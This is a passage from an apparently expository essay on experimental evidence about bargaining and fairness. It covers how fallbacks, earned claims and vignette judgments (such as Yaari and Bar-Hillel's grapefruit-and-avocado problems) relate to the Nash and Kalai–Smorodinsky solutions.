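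A dislike of inequality is another possible explanation. In 2013, Anbarci and Feltovich found that a simple model in which people care about each other's payoffs could explain their main results. It can also explain why people respond more when one fallback is above half. Suppose that, both in an agreement and at the fallbacks, every pound of difference between the payoffs bothers the poorer player as much as losing 50p and the richer one as much as losing 25p. With fallbacks of £4 and £2, the Nash solution applied to these adjusted payoffs gives each player exactly £5, and small changes in the fallbacks don't change the split. With fallbacks of £6 and £2, it gives £6.25 and £3.75, and the combined response to small changes from there is 1. So the fall in equal splits when one fallback is above half is compatible with both a focal point and a dislike of inequality.

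The comparison between the two games is better evidence. Anbarci and Feltovich see no plausible reason why people would dislike inequality more when they make simultaneous demands than when they exchange proposals. They conclude that dislike of inequality is at best part of the explanation, and may work mainly by influencing which agreements people treat as focal.

People also favour exact equality in a way that a steady dislike of inequality doesn't explain. Güth, Huck and Müller (2001) had proposers in an ultimatum game choose between keeping 85 per cent of the money and keeping a smaller share, which was 45, 50 or 55 per cent. Proposers chose 85 per cent much less often when the alternative was 50 than when it was 45 or 55. Keeping 55 per cent pays the proposer more than an equal split and is only slightly unequal, so it should have appealed to many of the same people.

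Players might also misunderstand the game or choose carelessly. In 2013, Anbarci and Feltovich tried a model in which people make mistakes, but less often when the mistakes cost more. It described the results with mixed success at best. Responses in the Aberdeen experiment grew slightly between the first and last rounds, but the increase was weakly significant at most. Confusion also fits poorly with the same participants' strong response when a fallback was above half. They evidently understood what the fallback was, though five rounds may be too few to learn how much they can demand.

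The way the experimenter presents the money may matter too. Anbarci and Feltovich suspect that if players received their fallbacks at the start and then bargained over the remainder, most would split the remainder equally. With fallbacks of £4 and £2, each would get £2 more, which is the Nash division. This version would differ from the original only in its description and in ruling out agreements that give a player less than their fallback. If they are right, this could help explain why Navarro and Veszteg later found that moving the zero point of a utility scale hardly affected agreements. The combined response measures the effect of moving the zero point, and in Aberdeen it was well below the predicted value unless one fallback exceeded half the money.

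### Very unequal fallbacks

People sometimes split money equally even when one person's fallback is more than half the total. In a 1982 experiment by Hoffman and Spitzer, one person in each pair could get roughly 80 per cent of the money by refusing to agree, which would leave the other with little or nothing. Many pairs still split equally. Anbarci and Feltovich point out that the pairs bargained face to face and had to sign a joint record of any agreement.

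In Paris and Tokyo, where bargainers were anonymous but could chat, 20 per cent of agreements in rounds with such a fallback were equal. In Aberdeen's unstructured bargaining, where players could not chat and had earned their fallbacks, the figure was 8 per cent. These experiments differ in too many ways to isolate one cause, but they suggest that a strong fallback earns most when the person who holds it doesn't have to face or answer the other party.

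Very unequal fallbacks can also make agreement less likely. Talks in Paris and Tokyo failed more often than usual in most of the rounds where one fallback was worth more than an equal share. One likely reason is that the parties have less to lose when one fallback is large. If A and B divide £10 with fallbacks of £4 and £2, they lose £4 between them by failing to agree. If A's fallback rises to £6, they lose only £2. The Nash solution would then give A £7 and B £3, so if B resents earning less, B can refuse and lose only £1. Refusing doesn't make the outcome more equal, though, because A still gets £4 more than B.

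The bargaining procedure also affects how often people fail to agree. In Aberdeen, 38 per cent of pairs failed to agree in the demand game and 20 per cent in unstructured bargaining. Most failures in the demand game can happen without either person being stubborn. In the example with fallbacks of £4 and £2, A may reasonably demand £6 and B £5, and together they lose £4 because neither could see the other's demand in advance. In unstructured bargaining they could have adjusted their demands, so the failures there look more like standoffs. Lack of time doesn't seem to have caused most of them, since two thirds of the bargainers who failed to agree made no proposal in the last 30 seconds.

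## Does earning a claim change the division people accept?

A worker may have a second job offer because they trained for years or because their uncle owns a firm. The Nash solution gives the worker the same share in both cases if the offers are equally good, but many people would say that the worker who trained deserves more. Experiments suggest that people divide equally less often when they have worked for their bargaining position than when the experimenter assigns it. In some experiments they instead divide the money in proportion to what each contributed. In others they tend to return each contribution and share the rest equally, which is often the Nash division.

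### How experimenters create a claim

One way to have people earn a claim is to make them win it in a contest. Hoffman and Spitzer (1985), in *Entitlements, Rights, and Fairness*, started from their 1982 experiment, in which many pairs had split the money equally despite very unequal fallbacks. In that experiment, the winner of a coin toss could take $12 and leave the other person with nothing, or the two could agree on how to divide $14. The Nash solution gives the winner $13, and deal-me-out gives $12. A winner who agreed to an equal split got $7, which was $5 less than they could have taken without an agreement.

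Perhaps these winners didn't think a coin toss gave them a right to $12. In the 1985 experiment, Hoffman and Spitzer chose some winners by coin toss and others by a game, and told some in each group that they had earned their position. McAdams (1998) reports in a review of the experiments that pairs still reached the outcome with the largest total over 90 per cent of the time. So a feeling of entitlement did little to stop pairs from reaching the largest total, though this figure doesn't show how it affected the shares. The design also separates the effect of how people won from the effect of being told they had earned their position. This is useful because someone who keeps $12 after being told they earned it may only be doing what they think the experimenter suggested.

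Other experimenters use dull tasks that require no special knowledge. In the slider task, people have a few minutes to drag as many of 48 on-screen sliders as they can to the exact middle. The score reflects dexterity as well as effort. In joint production, people's work or investments create the sum that they later divide, so everyone can see who contributed what. Experimenters can also let people build up claims through past performance and then provide too little money to pay those claims in full.

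Earning a position often changes a person's bargaining power as well as their moral claim. If good work raises someone's fallback, the amount they receive without a deal, they also lose less by refusing an offer. To isolate the effect of earning, an experimenter needs to compare two groups with the same fallbacks, where only one group earned them through work.

Not every task creates a strong claim. In Aberdeen, participants earned their fallbacks by coding words, but equal splits were still common. The better fallback usually went to whoever got the shorter words, so it depended a good deal on luck.

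The dictator game avoids the problem of fallbacks because the other person can't refuse. In *Hardnose the Dictator* (2002), Cherry, Frykblom and Shogren had dictators divide money they had earned. *When Norms are Abandoned*, a 2025 preprint by Pham, Jiang and Kamijo, lists this experiment among several in which earned wealth moved people further from an equal split.

### When claims add up to more than there is

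Suppose a firm promises two salespeople bonuses of £90 and £60, based on last year's sales, but has only £100 left. Call them A and B. At least three simple rules could divide the money:

| Rule | What it equalises | Division of £100 | Division if only £30 is left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | the payments | 50–50 | 15–15 |
| Proportional division | the fraction of each claim that the firm pays | 60–40 | 18–12 |
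| Equal losses | the amount each person goes without | 65–35 | 30–0 |

When the firm has £100, proportional division pays two thirds of each claim. Under equal losses, each claimant gives up £25, half of the £50 shortfall. Equal losses may seem less fair when the firm has only £30, because B's share of the £120 shortfall is then £60, which is B's entire claim, and B gets nothing.

Claims change a bargaining solution only if they affect the possible payoffs or the fallbacks. If both salespeople get nothing without an agreement, the Nash solution is 50–50, as it would be if they had never sold anything. If we add a rule that neither may receive more than their claim, the Nash solution stays at 50–50, because both claims are above £50. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each person the same fraction of the most they could get, so it moves to 60–40, because A can now get at most £90 and B at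 most £60. But if only £30 is left, either of them could get all of it, and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution returns to an equal split.

Gächter and Riedl (2005), in *Moral Property Rights in Bargaining with Infeasible Claims*, tested whether claims like these still matter when they cannot be met in full. They were interested in wage negotiations, international conflicts and welfare reforms, where people often feel entitled to something that is no longer available. They found that entitlements strongly influenced opening offers, how long the parties bargained, the concessions they made, and whether they reached an agreement.

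Fallbacks don't easily explain these effects, since a claim that nobody can meet gives a person nothing if talks fail. But the effects don't prove that both sides thought the claims were fair. The person with the larger claim has a selfish reason to bring it up. Both sides also know the claims, so 60–40 could become a focal point in the example even if neither salesperson cared about last year's work.

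### Three ideals of fairness in Norway

Removing the bargaining helps show what people think they owe each other after producing something together. Cappelen, Hole and colleagues did this in *The Pluralism of Fairness Ideals* (2007) with 96 first-year students at a Norwegian business school. Each student received 300 kroner (about $50), could invest 0, 100 or 200 in each of two games, and kept the rest. A random draw determined whether a student's investments were doubled or quadrupled. In each game, the two partners then each proposed a division of their joint income. The experimenters picked one proposal at random and carried it out, so nobody could refuse.

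Suppose person 1 invests 200 at the high rate and produces 800, while person 2 invests 100 at the low rate and produces 200. They have 1,000 to divide. Cappelen and colleagues compared three ideals:

- Strict egalitarians divide the total equally, so each person gets 500.
- Libertarians let people keep what they produced, so person 1 gets 800 and person 2 gets 200.
- Liberal egalitarians hold people responsible for their choices but not for their luck. The students chose their investments and had no control over their rates, so this ideal divides the total in proportion to investment. Person 1 gets 667 and person 2 gets 333.

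The proposals alone don't show how many students held each ideal. Someone who offers 20 per cent might be a libertarian who produced most of the money or a greedy egalitarian. On average, students offered their partners 27 per cent of the income. They offered nothing in 31 per cent of cases and exactly half in 27 per cent, and 75 of the 96 students offered less than any of the three ideals required. Average offers don't help either, because under every ideal two partners' fair offers add up to the whole income, so the average fair offer is always half.

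Cappelen and colleagues therefore estimated greed and ideals together. They assumed that a person keeps the amount y that maximises

γy − β(y − m)²/(2X),

where X is the total income, m is the share that the person considers fair for themselves, γ is the weight they put on money and β is the weight they put on fairness. The second term is a penalty that grows quickly as y moves away from m. Setting the derivative to zero gives

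y = m + γX/β.

In other words, people keep what they consider fair plus an extra share of the total, which is larger the less they care about fairness. At the estimated median weight on fairness, the extra share is about 13 per cent. The next table applies this to the example.

| Ideal | Person 1's fair share | Person 1 keeps | Person 2's fair share | Person 2 keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 500 | 630 | 500 | 630 |
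| Liberal egalitarian | 667 | 797 | 333 | 463 |
| Libertarian | 800 | 930 | 200 | 330 |

The extra slice is the same in every row, but the amounts kept depend differently on who invested more and who had the better rate. In 50 of the experiment's situations, partners differed only in investment, and only strict egalitarians think an equal split is fair. In 54 others, they differed only in their rate, and only libertarians think an unequal split is fair. The model also allows for random errors in each choice. Fitting it means finding the mix of ideals and the spread of weights on fairness that make the actual proposals most likely.

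The best estimate was 43.5 per cent strict egalitarians, 38.1 per cent liberal egalitarians and 18.4 per cent libertarians. The standard errors are 7 to 9 percentage points, so the true share of libertarians could plausibly be anywhere from about 5 to 31 per cent, and we can't tell which of the two egalitarian groups is larger. The evidence that all three ideals exist is stronger, since leaving any of them out made the model fit much worse.

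People also differed greatly in how much they cared about fairness. According to the estimates, about 35 per cent gave it so little weight that they would usually keep everything, 35 per cent mostly followed their ideal, and 30 per cent were in between. If someone always keeps everything, their choices don't show which ideal they hold, so the estimated shares holding each ideal mostly describe the students who gave something away. The model assumes that selfish people have the same mix of ideals as everyone else, which may be wrong.

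I'm also wary of reading the middle ideal as a reward for effort, because in this experiment it rewards a choice about where to put money. Of the 96 students, 85 invested all 300 kroner, putting 200 in one game and 100 in the other. So a student who invested more than their partner in one game had usually invested less in the other. I find it rather surprising that so many students seemed to reward this. They might respond more strongly to a partner who had worked an extra hour.

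Students might also have picked whichever ideal paid them most each time. Where the ideals disagreed, this would have justified raising one's own share from 50 to 59 per cent on average. Students did ask for slightly more in those situations, 73 per cent instead of 71, but the difference could have been chance. The model also fitted students with high and low rates of return about equally well, which it shouldn't have if each group had adopted the ideal that suited it.

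### Bargaining over what each person put in

In a negotiation, both parties have to accept the division, and what each contributed may also serve as a fallback if they fail to agree. Pham and colleagues report that equal division did worse than other rules in two experiments where people completed an effort task before bargaining, Feltovich (2019) and *Bargaining over a jointly produced pie* (Takeuchi and colleagues, 2022). They also report that proportional division prevailed in the second experiment, where people bargained over money they had produced together.

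In Paris and Tokyo, where nobody had earned their fallback, division in proportion to the fallbacks was the furthest from the agreements on average.

Pham and colleagues expected proportional division to win again in their experiment with 114 students in Japan. Before doing the slider task, each student chose one of three rules: equal division, equal gains or proportional division. In each of eight rounds, the better performer in a pair received an endowment of 400, 500 or 600 yen, and the other received 100, 200 or 300. Both endowments went into a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied to between 1,000 and 2,000 yen. If the pair didn't agree on a division, each student got their endowment back.

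With endowments of 400 and 100 and a pot of 2,000, the three rules give:

| Rule | Better performer | Other player |
|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Equal gains (also Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky) | 1,150 | 850 |
| Proportional division | 1,600 | 400 |

Equal gains was the most popular choice at 40 per cent, followed by proportional division at 35 per cent and equal division at 25 per cent. Since nobody knew yet how well they would do on the sliders, these choices are less self-interested than most statements about fairness. (Pham and colleagues call equal gains "liberal egalitarian", but it isn't the rule that has this name in the Norwegian experiment, which would divide the pot in proportion to the investments.)

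When two students who had chosen the same rule met, they could follow it or negotiate. Students were willing to follow the rule in 74 per cent of cases, but their willingness depended heavily on how much it paid them. The table shows the percentage who asked to negotiate.

| Rule both had chosen | 100 yen | 200 yen | 300 yen | 400 yen | 500 yen | 600 yen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7.1 | 35.7 | 66.7 |
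| Equal gains | 33.3 | 16.7 | 21.9 | 27.6 | 24.0 | 28.1 |
| Proportional division | 89.5 | 65.5 | 35.3 | 5.0 | 0 | 0 |

Nobody with a small endowment objected to equal division, and nobody with 500 or 600 yen objected to proportional division. Some of these percentages come from only a dozen or two decisions, but the pattern is clear. Many people who endorse a principle of desert before the work starts try to avoid it once they turn out to deserve less.

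Overall, 33 per cent wanted to leave proportional division and 15 per cent wanted to leave equal division. Pham and colleagues conclude that people are more firmly attached to equality, but leaving may also have been more tempting under proportional division. In the example, the better performer gets 150 yen less under equal division than under equal gains, while the other player gets 450 yen less under proportional division than under equal gains. In general, if the experimenters multiply the pot by k, the weaker player's loss under proportional division is k − 1 times the stronger player's loss under equal division. So whenever k is above 2, proportional division causes the larger loss, and the poorer player bears it.

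Equal gains again fit the results best when pairs negotiated. In unstructured bargaining, 52 per cent of payoffs were closer to equal gains than to either of the other rules. In the demand games, 46 per cent of demands were closest to equal gains and 27 per cent to proportional division.

A division can be closer to equal gains than to the other two rules and still be some way from it. Equal gains always lies between the other two, so a pair who compromised between equality and proportionality could easily end up in its range. In the example, the midpoint between equality and proportionality gives the better performer 1,300 yen, which counts towards equal gains although it is 150 yen away. The experimenters had also explained all three rules with pictures and examples, and "rule" was the most common word in the students' messages, apart from polite phrases. People who had never heard of equal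 gains might not have thought of it.

### Does earning revive the Nash solution?

In this experiment, a better performer who asked for 1,150 yen might have meant "I put in more" or "I have less to lose if we fail". Only the second reason affects the Nash solution. If the same two people contributed 400 and 100 yen but both got nothing if they failed to agree, the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and equal-gains solutions would all change to 1,000 yen each, while proportional division would stay at 1,600 and 400. If contributions still moved the agreement away from an equal split in that case, people must be responding to the contributions themselves.

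The Norwegian experiment comes close to this test, although nobody bargained in it. Students gained no power over the division by investing more, yet the estimates put more than half of them in the two groups that take investment into account. Gächter and Riedl's results suggest that claims also matter in bargaining, even without a matching fallback. Neither result fits the idea that earning a claim only makes people exploit their fallbacks more fully.

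Even if every pair agreed on the Nash division after an effort task, that would be weak evidence that people accept the Nash solution as a principle of fairness. The solution predicts the same division whether people earn their fallbacks or get them by coin toss, so it can't explain why earning them would matter. A norm of returning each person's contribution and splitting the profit equally can explain that, and it gives the same division as the Nash solution whenever contributions equal fallbacks. Pham and colleagues had no group with unearned endowments, so their experiment can't show how much of the support for equal gains arose because participants had earned theirs.

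It does contain one small hint, from pairs who tied on the sliders, where the computer chose at random who would get the larger endowment. Among students who shared the equal-gains rule, those who had tied were about 30 percentage points more likely to ask to negotiate. Some students wrote that their equal scores were a reason to disregard the division the rule prescribed. The effect wasn't statistically significant for the other two rules, so it may not be reliable. But the fallbacks were just as unequal in tied pairs as in other pairs, so the Nash solution gives no reason for tied pairs to behave differently.

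## What do people with no stake judge to be fair?

In the slider experiment in Japan, many students tried to avoid proportional division once they learned what they would lose by it. People who judge a division between strangers have no such reason to change their minds, but their judgments don't support any single bargaining solution either. Most want equal benefits when health is at stake, but far fewer do when the recipients differ in how much they enjoy something. In a negotiation, they tend to favour the side with the stronger position.

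### Asking about other people's shares

Researchers usually collect these judgments with vignettes, short descriptions of invented situations followed by a question about what would be fair. They write several versions that differ in one detail and give each version to a different group of people. If the groups' answers differ by more than chance would explain, the detail probably caused the difference.

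Respondents have no money at stake and don't need anyone's consent, so neither self-interest nor fear of a refusal can explain their answers. Having a stake can change what people consider fair as well as what they do. Le Pargneux and Cushman, in *Moral Judgment Is Sensitive to Bargaining Power*, cite experiments in which players with an advantage adjusted their idea of a fair division to suit themselves. In some experiments, disadvantaged players adjusted theirs in the other player's favour.

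Yaari and Bar-Hillel concede they have no evidence that their respondents would divide real goods as they did on paper. They argue that these answers are the relevant ones for a theory of justice, even if people act differently.

### Twelve grapefruit and twelve avocados

Between 1978 and 1980, Yaari and Bar-Hillel put most of their questions to applicants to the Hebrew University, who were mostly aged 18 to 23. Each applicant got one question at the end of the entrance examination and had five minutes to choose the most just division from a list. They could write in a different division, but hardly anyone did.

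In the basic version, Jones and Smith share 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados. Both want the fruit only for a certain vitamin, and more of it is always better. Jones's body gets 100 milligrams of the vitamin from a grapefruit and nothing from an avocado, while Smith's gets 50 milligrams from either. They can't trade afterwards.

Avocados are useless to Jones, so every efficient division gives them all to Smith. If Jones gets g grapefruit and Smith gets the rest, then

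Jones's vitamins = 100g

Smith's vitamins = 50(24 − g)

Each grapefruit that goes to Jones instead of Smith raises the total by 50 milligrams, so the utilitarian solution gives Jones all 12. If both get nothing without an agreement, the Nash solution maximises 5,000g(24 − g), where g is the number of grapefruit Jones gets, and this also gives Jones all 12. Either person could get at most 1,200 milligrams, so the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives them equal amounts, 800 milligrams each, with 8 grapefruit going to Jones. Dividing the milligrams equally gives the same result, and so does maximin, the rule associated with Rawls, which makes the worse-off person as well off as possible.

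The division depends on what each person would get without an agreement. If each would keep half of the grapefruit and half of the avocados, both start with 600 milligrams, and the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions give Jones 9 grapefruit. If Smith receives the avocados in any case and they bargain only over the grapefruit, both solutions give Jones 6.

Of 163 respondents, 82 per cent gave Jones 8 grapefruit and only 2 per cent gave him all 12. Groups of economists in Israel and the United States gave almost the same answers. This counts against the utilitarian solution, and against the Nash solution with a fallback of nothing, but it can't distinguish the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution from equal division. Yaari and Bar-Hillel therefore reduced the amount of vitamin that Smith gets from each fruit. The table shows how many grapefruit each rule gives Jones.

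| | Smith gets 50 mg per fruit | Smith gets 20 mg | Smith gets 9.1 mg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Nash, fallback of nothing | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky, fallback of half of each fruit | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky, fallback of nothing | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky, grapefruit only | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Equal division or maximin | 8 | 4 | 2 |
| Most common answer | 8 (82%) | 4 (82%) | 2 (38%) |

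The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky answers stay the same because a change in Smith's metabolism only changes the unit of his utility scale, and both solutions are scale invariant. But when Smith absorbed less, most respondents gave him more fruit to make up for it. Bargainers in Paris and Tokyo also violated scale invariance, but they may have been protecting their own earnings, whereas these respondents had none to protect.

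Support for equal vitamins fell from 82 to 38 per cent when Smith could absorb only 9.1 milligrams per fruit. Equality then gives each person about 200 milligrams. Raising Jones's share from 2 grapefruit to 6 gives him 400 milligrams more and Smith only 36 less, and 27 per cent of respondents chose this division. Only 52 people answered this version, but the drop in support is too large to put down to chance. Many people apparently want to compensate Smith for a poor metabolism, but only until Jones loses too much.

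### Needs, tastes and beliefs

Yaari and Bar-Hillel then kept the original numbers and changed what they stood for. In one version, Jones will buy grapefruit for up to $1.00 a pound and detests avocados, while Smith will buy either fruit for up to $0.50 a pound. Both are in the same income-tax bracket, so the difference should reflect taste, not income. In another version, Jones believes that a grapefruit contains 100 milligrams of the vitamin and an avocado none, Smith believes that both contain 50, and nobody can find out who is right.

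| Jones receives | Needs (163 people) | Tastes (122 people) | Beliefs (145 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 grapefruit and 6 avocados | 8% | 9% | 34% |
| 6 grapefruit | 0% | 4% | 4% |
| 8 grapefruit | 82% | 28% | 51% |
| 9 grapefruit | 8% | 24% | 4% |
| 12 grapefruit | 2% | 35% | 7% |

If we treat the stated numbers as utilities, each bargaining solution gives the same division in all three versions, but the respondents' answers differed. When the numbers described tastes, the most common answer was to give all the grapefruit to Jones, who values them more. Almost nobody chose that division when the numbers described needs.

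Lowering Smith's price to $0.20 won him little sympathy. Only 6 per cent of 102 respondents gave Jones 4 grapefruit, the division that equalises what the two would pay for their shares. The proportion who gave Jones all 12 rose from 35 to 47 per cent, though part of that rise may come from people who would have chosen 9, a popular option that was missing from the new list. Jones's average barely moved, from 9.4 grapefruit to 9.3, whereas in the vitamin versions the same change in Smith's number cut it from 8.0 to 4.7.

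Bar-Hillel (1992), in *Judgments of Distributive Justice*, similarly reports that respondents gave larger shares to people who benefit less from each unit when the benefit is a need, but to people who get more pleasure from each unit when it is a matter of taste. Only a minority wanted to divide in proportion to beliefs.

A good argument for ignoring beliefs is that the fruit's actual contents are the same for Jones and Smith, so neither has a special claim and each should get half of everything. But by their own beliefs, both would do better if Jones got 9 grapefruit and Smith got 3 grapefruit and all the avocados, so an outsider who insists on equal halves overrules them both.

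Yaari and Bar-Hillel avoided this complication with a story about an inheritance of $1,000. One brother is sure the estate is worth $1,200, and the other is sure it is worth $800. They aren't on speaking terms, so neither will learn what the other received. A 500–500 split gives each brother half the money, while 600–400 gives each what he believes to be half, and no other split would please both brothers more. Of 62 respondents, 52 per cent chose the equal split and 48 per cent chose 600–400.

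Some respondents may have been looking for a correct answer, since the question came with an examination. The vitamin questions also stated how many milligrams each person would get, so a division that gave 800 to both stood out. In the beliefs version, half the respondents chose this division even though the two figures of 800 rest on contradictory assumptions about the fruit. More than half of a group of 44 economists, who had several weeks to think about it, also chose it. Lecture audiences who volunteered answers without an examination responded much as the applicants did, so the examination probably isn't the main explanation. The matching numbers may still have attracted people.

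### The same payoffs from different fruit

Another problem keeps the payoffs the same and again bases them on health. Each grapefruit now contains 100 milligrams of vitamin F, and each avocado 100 milligrams of vitamin G. Jones needs F, but his body uses up half a milligram of G for every milligram of F it absorbs. Smith needs only G.

Now they compete for the avocados. If Jones gets *a* avocados and enough grapefruit to go with them, he absorbs 200*a* milligrams of F, up to a maximum of 1,200, and Smith gets 100(12 − *a*) milligrams of G. So Smith loses 1 milligram for every 2 that Jones gains, as in the first problem, and the two problems have the same set of possible payoffs. The fallbacks also match, whether each person would otherwise get nothing or half of each fruit.

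| Milligrams for Jones and Smith | First problem (163 people) | New problem (110 people) |
|---|---|---|
| 600 and 600 | 8% | 2% |
| 600 and 900 | 0% | 23% |
| 800 and 800 | 82% | 37% |
| 900 and 750 | 8% | not offered |
| 1,200 and 600 | 2% | 38% |

Yaari and Bar-Hillel left out one option by mistake. The omission can't explain why support for 800 each fell, because an extra option would more likely have drawn people away from that division.

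The physical division of the fruit may explain part of the change. In the first problem, Jones can get 1,200 milligrams only by taking every grapefruit, the one fruit that both can use. In the new problem he needs 6 of the 12 avocados, so the division with the same payoffs now splits the contested fruit equally.

Bargaining solutions can't reflect this difference, because they use only the possible payoffs and the fallback, which are the same in both problems. A new formula that used only those inputs couldn't reflect it either. *A Questionnaire-Experimental Study of Equity Evaluations Over Time* presents these findings as evidence against welfarism, the idea that only utilities matter.

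### Did respondents reject the rule or the utilities?

A defender of the bargaining solutions can reply that the respondents rejected the stated utilities and kept the rule. Perhaps they thought that an illness affects Jones's life more than his enthusiasm for grapefruit does, so the same number shouldn't represent both. In the beliefs version, they may have cared about the vitamins each person would actually absorb. Yaari and Bar-Hillel accept that the utilitarian and maximin rules can lead to a different division if utility is defined this way.

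This reply helps equal division more than it helps the Nash or Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. If a respondent thinks that each dollar of Jones's enjoyment should count half as much as Smith's, equal division changes accordingly. Such weights don't affect the other two solutions because they are scale invariant. If Jones and Smith get nothing without an agreement, the Nash solution still gives Jones 12 grapefruit and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution still gives him 8.

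The same goes for the problem with two vitamins. Respondents could reasonably doubt that 800 milligrams of F does Jones as much good as 800 milligrams of G does Smith. That doubt would explain why fewer of them equalised the numbers, but it doesn't change the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions.

To make these two solutions fit the responses, we would have to change the shape of the utility functions, not only their units. Suppose Jones's health improves with the square root of his vitamins, so that the first few grapefruit help him most, while Smith's improves in direct proportion. The Nash solution then maximises √g × (24 − g), which gives Jones 8 grapefruit, the most popular answer in the first problem. But it also gives him 8 when Smith absorbs only 20 milligrams per fruit, a case in which most respondents gave him 4. More complicated functions might fit both answers, but choosing them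 after seeing the answers would be no more convincing here than in the bargaining experiments.

Another reply is to use one rule for needs and a different one for tastes. Yaari and Bar-Hillel answer that this works only for invented problems, where we are told which is which. They borrow the philosopher Ronald Dworkin's example of a sculptor whose art requires very expensive materials, which could be a need, a taste or a matter of productivity. Beliefs can also look like tastes. If Jones and Smith would both pay one cent per milligram of vitamin, in the beliefs version Jones will pay $1.00 for a grapefruit and Smith will pay $0.50. An observer who sees only the prices can't tell whether they differ in their tastes or in their beliefs about nutrition. Separate rules for needs and tastes also can't explain the different answers to the two vitamin problems, since both concern needs.

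Later researchers have used the same approach to test theories of justice more widely. Konow (2003), in *Which Is the Fairest One of All?*, assessed the main theories by how well they describe what people consider fair. Schokkaert and Tarroux (2021), in *Empirical research on ethical preferences*, looked for support for prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more the worse off the recipient is. They found this hard to test directly, but many respondents questioned one of its main components, the principle that moving income from a richer person to a poorer one is an improvement as long as the poorer person doesn't end up the richer of the two. Estimates of how much people dislike inequality also depended on how researchers framed the question.

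### The same money as a bargain or a donation

The fruit problems did not involve negotiation. In *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral judgments about resource divisions*, Roberts-Gaal, Le Pargneux and Cushman (2025) asked people with no stake for the morally best way to split a fixed amount between two parties, one of whom had an advantage. In one study the parties were in a take-it-or-leave-it negotiation, and in another they could trade with a third party. In both, the judgments overwhelmingly favoured the advantaged party, and classic bargaining models predicted them precisely. When the money was a donation, the judgments reversed and reflected a concern for equality or for the party who was worse off.

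An earlier version of the work, *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral intuitions about resource divisions*, reports on 887 participants and describes the donation and negotiation settings as closely matched. *Hard bargains and even splits* reports the same reversal among 6,304 participants in nine countries.

An advantage can raise someone's share in one setting and lower it in the other, as a simple example (not from these studies) shows. Suppose A and B can share £100 if they agree. If they don't, A gets £40 elsewhere and B gets nothing. The Nash solution gives A £70 and B £30, so each gets £30 more than they would without a deal. Now suppose A already owns £40, B owns nothing, and a donor has £100 to give them. To leave them equally well off, the donor should give A £30 and B £70.

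Part of this difference could arise without any respect for bargaining power. In the negotiation, A gives up £40 by agreeing, but in the donation A keeps it. Someone who thinks both should gain the same amount will therefore recommend £70 for A and £30 for B in the negotiation, and £50 each in the donation. However, equalising gains would never give the poorer person the larger share of a donation. Equalising final wealth would, but it would give each person £50 in the negotiation. Someone who favours A in the negotiation and B in the donation is therefore using different principles for the two settings.

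We also can't infer from the judgments about negotiations which bargaining solution people have in mind, because the Nash, Kalai–Smorodinsky and equal-gains solutions all give the same split when two parties divide a fixed sum of money.

Le Pargneux and Cushman found a similar effect in everyday situations where nobody divides money. In five experiments, 3,025 participants in the United States judged scenarios in which two people could both benefit if one of them did something unpleasant. In one, Frank has dropped his wedding ring down a well and Sam has dropped a cheap watch. One of them has to climb down into the mud while the other holds the rope. Sam has less to lose if neither goes, so he has more bargaining power. Across the scenarios, participants thought it more acceptable for the person with more bargaining power to ask the other to do the unpleasant task, or to refuse to do it,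 than for the person with less.

It is hard to tell whether participants were deferring to power. The party with less to gain from an agreement has more power, so a participant could reach the same judgment by thinking that whoever benefits most should do the work. In another scenario, James and Bob share a cab that gets the first of them home in 30 minutes and the second in an hour. By train, the trip would take James two hours and Bob slightly more than one, say 65 minutes.

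| Dropped first | James saves | Bob saves | Total saved | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| James | 90 minutes | 5 minutes | 95 minutes | 450 |
| Bob | 60 minutes | 35 minutes | 95 minutes | 2,100 |

The Nash solution drops Bob first because he has the better alternative. But anyone who wants to share the time saved more equally would also drop him first, without considering who has more bargaining power.

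Participants' judgments also depended on which party had more power, but not on how much more. In the Nash solution for dividing money, by contrast, a party with a better fallback gets a larger share. A chore that only one person can do leaves less room to adjust for the size of the power difference, though participants could still have rated a request as slightly more or less acceptable.

### Are people egalitarian by default?

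The reversal between negotiations and donations is hard to reconcile with the claim that people prefer equality unless self-interest or power interferes. The participants had no money at stake and nobody could refuse their recommendation, yet they still favoured the stronger side in a negotiation. The donation results suggest that many people have egalitarian concerns but don't think every division should be based on them.

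One explanation comes from contractualism, a family of theories that base morality on agreements that rational people would make. Le Pargneux (2025), in *Contractualist Moral Cognition*, distinguishes two traditions. Followers of Hobbes, such as the philosopher David Gauthier, ask what self-interested people would agree to. Followers of Kant, including Rawls, require the parties to negotiate as equals. Gauthier originally proposed that each party should keep the largest relative concession as small as possible. A party's relative concession is

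(best payoff − agreed payoff) / (best payoff − fallback),

which is 1 minus the fraction of its largest possible gain that it receives. With two parties, the larger concession is smallest when both are equal, so Gauthier's rule is the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. A better fallback counts in a party's favour under this rule, as it did in the judgments about negotiations. A donation doesn't need the recipients' agreement, so their bargaining positions are irrelevant to it.

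Someone who thinks A should get £70 in a negotiation may still think it unjust that A had the better alternative to begin with. The question about the split doesn't cover this, so the answers are at most evidence that people accept the result of bargaining from the positions the parties happen to hold.

These judgments also make it more puzzling that bargainers in Aberdeen responded so little to fallbacks below half the money. If neutral judges think a stronger fallback should have its full effect, a shared sense of fairness can't explain why the bargainers gave it less. However, the Aberdeen fallbacks depended a good deal on luck, and neutral judges might not think a lucky fallback justifies an unequal split.

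Equality also did poorly when 378 people judged how to divide resources among groups of 2 to 18. *Modeling fairness judgments of splits between multiple parties* fitted three rules to each participant's choices. Proportional division fitted best for about half the participants, equalising net gains (which the study treats as the Nash solution) for about 40 per cent, and equal division for fewer than 10 per cent. In one experiment, participants moved a slider that changed the whole division at once, and those whose choices best fitted the Nash solution came only roughly close to it. In the other, participants could also press a button for each of the three rules, and the Nash group tended to select the Nash division exactly. The buttons may have helped people find a division they already had in mind, or suggested it to them.

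## Do people in different societies accept the same division?

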